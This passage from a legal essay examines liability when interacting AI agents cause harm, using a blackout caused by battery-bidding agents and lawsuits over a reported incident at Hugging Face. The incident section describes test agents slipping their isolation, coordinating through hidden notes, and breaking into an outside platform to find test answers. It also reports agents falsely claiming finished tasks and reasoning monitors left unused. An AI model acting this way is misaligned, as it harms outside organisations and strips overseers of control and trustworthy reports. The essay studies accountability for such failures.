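| The developer could have built in a fixed reserve rule, or the operator could have overridden the agent, and either would have been enough | Essential (1) | Essential (1) |
| The rule works only if the developer builds it and the operator switches it on, and neither did its part | Not essential (1/2) | Not essential (1/2) |
| The developer built the rule and the operator switched it off | Not a cause (0) | Essential (1) |
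| The developer could only have refused to sell, and the operator, which could have overridden the agent, would have bought a similar one elsewhere | Not essential (1/2) | Essential (1) |

In the second situation, each company can blame the others to avoid responsibility, just as the three operators can. In the fourth, the developer can use Thompson's excuse that someone else would have done it. That excuse fails if the court compares the developer's conduct with selling a safer agent rather than with selling nothing.

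Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that an act can be a cause in one model and not in another, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this a strength, because people can then argue about which model fits the world, as lawyers already do. That is fair, but the formula can't determine which model to use. A court in a negligence case can sensibly choose by comparing what the company did with what a careful company would have done. If a careful developer would have built in a fixed rule, one that didn't can't defend itself by saying it might have refused to sell.

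The period considered matters too, because an agent that wasn't essential on the night of the blackout may have been essential to the months of learning before it. Halpern's version doesn't allow two variables to influence each other, but a modeller can usually work within this limit by giving each evening its own variables, so that one agent's bid on Monday affects another's bid on Tuesday.

### Finding the agent that went wrong

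All of these tests depend on knowing what each agent did and what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who debug teams of AI agents face a similar task, which they call failure attribution. Their first benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time identified the agent in about 54% of cases and the step in only 14%.

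Scores have since risen a lot. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. Its best results on Who&When were 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, it scored 80.3% for the step, and 85.4% for the agent on the 89 runs that counted toward the agent score.

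A court should be cautious about these figures because both benchmarks build in a but-for test. They define the decisive step as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs, each made by injecting one error into a successful run. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* includes only errors that changed the outcome from success to failure. It therefore could not include a blackout that happens only when two fleets withhold, since one error would not cause it. For failures that no single correction would fix, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most, but three identical fleets would tie under that definition.

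High scores may also reflect clues that have nothing to do with causation. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier on two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*. It found 95–100% of the faulty steps from each step's reasoning, without comparing steps. In one system, the recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the injected error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error, the scores of models trained on those labels fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of models not trained on the labels fell by at most 9. That is somewhat reassuring about Deng and colleagues' results, since they used general-purpose models without training them on the labels.

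Experts also disagree about the right answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark 289 runs independently. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which step caused the failure. Often they had different ideas of what the agents should have done, such as whether to search the web or write code first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a rule about duties into their labels. If one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, they hold the checker responsible. The rule is defensible, but it assigns blame by role, much as a court might blame an operator for failing to supervise.

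Rerunning an agent gives better evidence than reading its record. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent many times from different points in 47 of its failed runs and measured how its chance of success changed. They also asked four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the step where the chance of success fell most, and at about two-thirds of the steps the models chose, it didn't fall at all. In many failures, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at a single one. Each run involved only one agent and needed 331 restarts on average. Three agents reacting to one another would probably need many more.

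A rerun can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished record isn't enough to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. They want investigators to restore the system to an earlier point, check that an unchanged rerun matches the original, then change one thing the agent sees and let it continue. In one test without a language model, they restored 24 saved states several times each. The copies always matched one another but differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low rate of random tool failures and in 20 at a higher rate. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed the differences. The final results didn't change in any of these cases, so the error would have been easy to miss. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns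 steps and uses the Shapley value for errors that interact, but its author has validated it only on artificial examples with known answers.

### Records and identities

Chen and colleagues show that fuller records make it easier to find the cause of a failure. With full records, including the instructions and messages each agent received, their main method identified the responsible component in 66% of 220 failures and the responsible step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it identified the component in 54% and the step in 17%. They estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) checked how each agent used what it received from others, which improved accuracy in identifying the step by 2.4 to 3.4 points. In one of their examples, a program correctly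 named Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart, and the next agent misread this as Quincy and Honolulu. Finding which of them made the mistake requires a record of both what the program produced and what the next agent did with it.

When agents choose other agents, there may be no such record. Anita Srinivasan (2026), then a law student, describes a case in which company X's agent passes part of a task to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's. No person chose that combination, and the company that deployed the first agent may not know that the others took part. She argues that three legal rules are then hard to apply. Product liability for components assumes that a manufacturer selected them in advance. An employer's liability for its workers assumes that somebody authorised the work. Liability for joint wrongdoers requires evidence of what each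 contributed, and handoffs between agents usually leave none.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity linked to its developer, so that victims could work out whom to sue. Finally, legislatures would decide how to divide liability when agents combine without human approval. They could choose joint and several liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise.

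By June 2026, when Srinivasan wrote, much of the technical work was under way:

- The US standards agency NIST had started an initiative on AI agents in February, with identity and authentication as a priority.
- OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software monitoring, had published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls.
- Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol already defined how agents communicate across companies' systems.
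- A group at the web standards body W3C was working on how agents identify and find each other.
- Singapore had published a governance framework for agents in January.

What was missing, in her view, was a law that required companies to use any of this.

Such a law would help most where agents delegate to one another. It would also help in the shared-forecast version if the log covered what the forecasting service received and sent. In the learned version, the agents pass nothing to one another, and each bid can already be traced to its bidder. This version is a case of what Reid and colleagues call diffuse causation. A court would want to know what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently, and it couldn't learn that from a log of messages. Operators would also have to keep each agent's exact version, memory and settings, and the state of any random-number generator. To run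 the agents together, the court would need copies from all three companies, and competitors are unlikely to hand those over unless the market's rules or a judge require it.

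## What developers and operators could foresee

Even if a court can replay the three agents' bids, it has to decide what the companies behind them knew, or should have known, before the blackout. A company can't join a common plan without knowing of it, and a negligence claim fails if a careful company couldn't have foreseen the harm. The court can mostly ignore this question only under strict liability.

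### Four standards and one test report

Before the winter, a laboratory simulates 100 evenings of tight supply with copies of the three agents run by the battery operators Alder, Birch and Cedar. On 20 of them, at least two agents withhold power and the simulated town loses power. The laboratory sends its report to each operator. Alder's manager reads it and changes nothing. Birch's manager hears from a friend at the laboratory that the results look bad, and tells staff to delete the report unread. Cedar's manager means to read it but forgets.

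*Virtual certainty* is the strictest standard, and the International Criminal Court applies it to co-perpetrators. Alder expected a one-in-five chance of a blackout on a tight evening, which is far from certain. But if the winter has 20 such evenings with the same risk on each, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Whether the standard is met therefore depends on the period the court considers. The Lubanga judges looked at a recruitment drive lasting about a year and didn't ask whether any particular day would bring in a child under 15, which helps a prosecutor who wants to count the whole winter. Alder could reply that its agent kept learning, so the laboratory's figure might not have held. The patient's death was also much less certain than the blackout.

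*Recklessness* means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without a good reason. Alder was reckless if a reserve rule would have cost it only a little profit.

When a law requires knowledge, *wilful blindness* can satisfy the requirement. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Birch meets this test if its manager really thought the report described a danger, but a court would then treat Birch as knowing only what the report contained, a risk of one in five. Cedar doesn't meet the test, because forgetting isn't deliberate.

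*Reasonable foreseeability* covers all three operators, since a careful company would have read the report.

| Standard | Alder read the report | Birch had it deleted | Cedar forgot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual certainty of a blackout | Not for one evening, arguably for a whole winter | At most the same as Alder | No |
| Knowledge of the test results | Yes | Yes, through wilful blindness | No |
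| Recklessness | Yes | Probably | No |
| Reasonable foreseeability | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The kind of harm and how it happens

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him severely. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns were a foreseeable kind of harm from the lamps, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion that caused them.

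This rule is very useful to people harmed by interacting agents, because a developer can rarely predict whether agents will withhold power by learning from each other's bids, following the same forecast or exchanging messages. Under *Hughes*, it is enough that a careful developer would have foreseen several fleets withholding power at the same time and leaving the town short.

The defendants would rely on *Doughty v Turner* (1964). A worker knocked a cover into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a bystander. The Court of Appeal rejected the bystander's claim, although burns from an ordinary splash were foreseeable. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the outcome here would largely depend on how a court describes the harm. The town would describe it as a power cut caused by batteries that didn't sell power, while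 the developers would describe it as a new form of coordination between learning systems.

Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, call a similar problem the "negligence dilemma". People who deploy an AI system can foresee that it might cause harm, but not how. If that excuses them, nobody is responsible, and if it doesn't, they are in effect strictly liable. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez reject the excuse because unpredictability is a reason to take care. A zoo director who lets a tiger out can't avoid liability by arguing that tigers are uncontrollable. The paper suggests that states could limit criminal liability to people who fall below the state of the art or don't take reasonable measures to control the risk.

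Comparing AI agents to an escaped tiger is slightly unfair, because everybody knows what a tiger might do. With AI agents, the main dispute is over which kinds of harm a company should expect, and the answer changes as more of those harms occur.

### What was public by late 2026

Developers had plenty of general warnings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) described three ways in which groups of agents fail: they share a goal but don't coordinate, they clash over conflicting goals, or they cooperate at other people's expense, for example by withholding power together. By then, experiments had also shown pricing agents keeping prices high without being told to collude.

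*Agents of Chaos*, released in February 2026, describes how twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. A study like this is good evidence that a failure is foreseeable, because it shows that the failure can happen. It doesn't measure how often the failure will happen, so it is poor evidence that the failure is virtually certain.

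Agents have since caused real incidents, and the most detailed account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, the company was testing how well several models could hack, with some safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead, they left each other notes in a store of software packages, shared ways of reaching the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. Nobody had told them to do this. One agent stopped because the intrusion seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO". Other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

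Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the three hadn't noticed. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

### Whom the lawsuits blame

Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue, but in September a legal nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

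California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

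*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair objection to whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because labs that have identified the problem can't easily claim that they couldn't have foreseen the next incident.

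A few days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in one lawsuit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with separate incidents, such as a false report to the Philadelphia police, rather than a harm that the companies' agents caused together.

Criminal charges would be harder to prove. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a company might be reckless under the federal computer-crime statute if it runs a capable hacking model with safeguards off and some connection to the internet. But the provision they cite applies to someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would have to prove intent to enter as well as recklessness about the damage. Cohen and colleagues note that no court has decided how to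 measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Lawyers mostly expect these events to make later claims easier. Experts consulted by the Independent Tribune think breaches will be easier to call foreseeable if they become more frequent. The law professor Ryan Calo is more cautious in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful. In his view, claimants would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while norms about reasonable practice are still emerging. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would remove the need to prove carelessness by treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, for which American law imposes strict liability.

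Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling agents "rogue" because it draws attention away from managers' decisions. It is hard to foresee which weakness an agent will exploit, but much easier to foresee trouble from running hacking agents without monitoring them.

For a battery developer, the July incident is a useful warning that agents can pool their efforts without being instructed to. But all those agents belonged to one company, and breaking into computers is a different kind of harm from withholding power. The pricing experiments are closer to the battery case, and a specialist developer should probably have known of them by late 2026. A small operator that bought its agent ready-made has a better excuse for not knowing.

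### When each company knows half

OpenAI built its agents and also ran them, so the plaintiffs don't have to ask which company's knowledge counts. In the battery case, the developers and operators know different things. Imagine that the laboratory never ran its simulation. Each developer knows that its agent withholds on about 30% of tight evenings, but not which other agents it will meet. Each operator knows that the town goes dark if two fleets withhold, but not how often the agents do so. If the agents decide independently, the chance of a blackout on a tight evening is:

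3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

If the agents always move together, it is 30%. Neither company can work this out from what it knows alone.

Meta's incident may have involved a similar division of knowledge. Meta said that Irregular, an outside company that runs security tests for it, had misconfigured the test, which gave the model internet access. Meta presumably knew more about the model, and Irregular more about the test environment.

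American courts disagree about whether to combine what different employees know, even within one company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 at a time using several smaller cheques, and the bank hadn't reported the withdrawals. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. In 2010, another appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge to show that a government contractor had knowingly made false claims.

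This disagreement could matter to OpenAI. By its own account, one of its teams saw in late May that an agent was using the improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after agents had disabled the package store, security staff opened an incident. They rebuilt the store and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know about the message board. Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Under the bank ruling, a court could treat OpenAI as knowing both that its agents were communicating and that it was restarting the tests. Under the later ruling, at least one person would have to have known both facts. The difference hardly matters in negligence, because a careful company passes warnings on. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs", which covers both knowing about the problem and failing to notice it.

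Courts generally don't combine what independent companies know, and rightly, since a developer could then be guilty because of something only its customer had noticed. A better solution is to require each company to find out more and share it. A developer could test several agents together and tell operators how often two or more withhold. An operator could tell its developer how many fleets serve the town and how small the margin is. A company that skipped these steps could be negligent because of what it should have known, and courts wouldn't have to combine the two companies' knowledge.

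Operators would also have to watch what their agents do, not just what they report. In *Agents of Chaos*, some agents reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so a battery operator should check the market's own record of bids. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on the July tests. It estimates its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is fairly strong evidence that a practical precaution existed, though OpenAI has since improved the system with the benefit of hindsight.

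Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards, since a written risk analysis can be a good defence to recklessness. But it can also prove that a company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Companies might respond by writing less down, so it matters that the law also covers wilful blindness and risks a company should have known about.

### Monday's warning and Tuesday's blackout

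Now suppose Cedar has had no report. On Monday its analyst tells the manager that Cedar's agent withheld power on 12 recent evenings, and that the other two fleets did the same each time. The lights stayed on because the town needed less than 50 megawatts, which the other suppliers could provide. Demand on Tuesday is forecast to be 100 megawatts. The manager leaves the agent running, and on Tuesday all three fleets withhold power.

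| Standard | Before the warning | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual certainty | No | Possibly, if the manager had no reason to expect the pattern to break |
| Wilful blindness | No | Unnecessary, because the manager knows; relevant if the manager had told the analyst to stop looking |
| Recklessness | No | Yes, without a good reason for waiting |
| Reasonable foreseeability | Perhaps, if a careful operator would have checked sooner | Yes |

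The warning matters most for recklessness, which depends on what the manager actually knew. It is still doubtful that a blackout was virtually certain, because higher demand on Tuesday might have raised the six o'clock price enough for the agents to sell. The warning can make Cedar reckless about Tuesday's blackout, but not about the 12 evenings before the warning.

A court would give Cedar some time to check the analyst's work. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false. A battery operator might reasonably need longer, but a day is enough time to limit how much the agent can withhold.

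Cedar could still say that selling its own 40 megawatts would have left the town 10 megawatts short. But after the warning, it could also have told the market or the network company. *R v Miller* (1983) is a useful precedent from English criminal law. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without calling for help. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger by accident and did nothing to stop it once he knew. Cedar's agent had likewise helped to create the danger before anyone at Cedar knew about it. Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez's list of punishable conduct also includes failing to update an AI system after recognising a flaw that puts critical infrastructure at risk.

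If Cedar had warned the town and the town had done nothing, a court might reduce the town's damages. Mishcon de Reya describes the UK taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer route exists.

Leaving the agent running doesn't in itself make Cedar part of a common plan. If Alder and Birch don't know what their agents are doing, there is no plan for Cedar to join, however much its manager knows. There is probably no common plan either if all three managers receive the same warning on Monday and each separately decides to carry on, because they haven't agreed to anything.

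It would be different if Alder and Birch had already agreed to withhold and Cedar's manager discovered this on Monday. Cedar could then join by letting them know, even indirectly, that it would leave its agent alone. If Cedar kept quiet and enjoyed the higher price, the case that it shared their plan would be weak. But a rule like the Rome Statute's provision on group crimes could still cover Cedar if withholding were a crime and Cedar, knowing what the others intended, kept its agent running in order to contribute.
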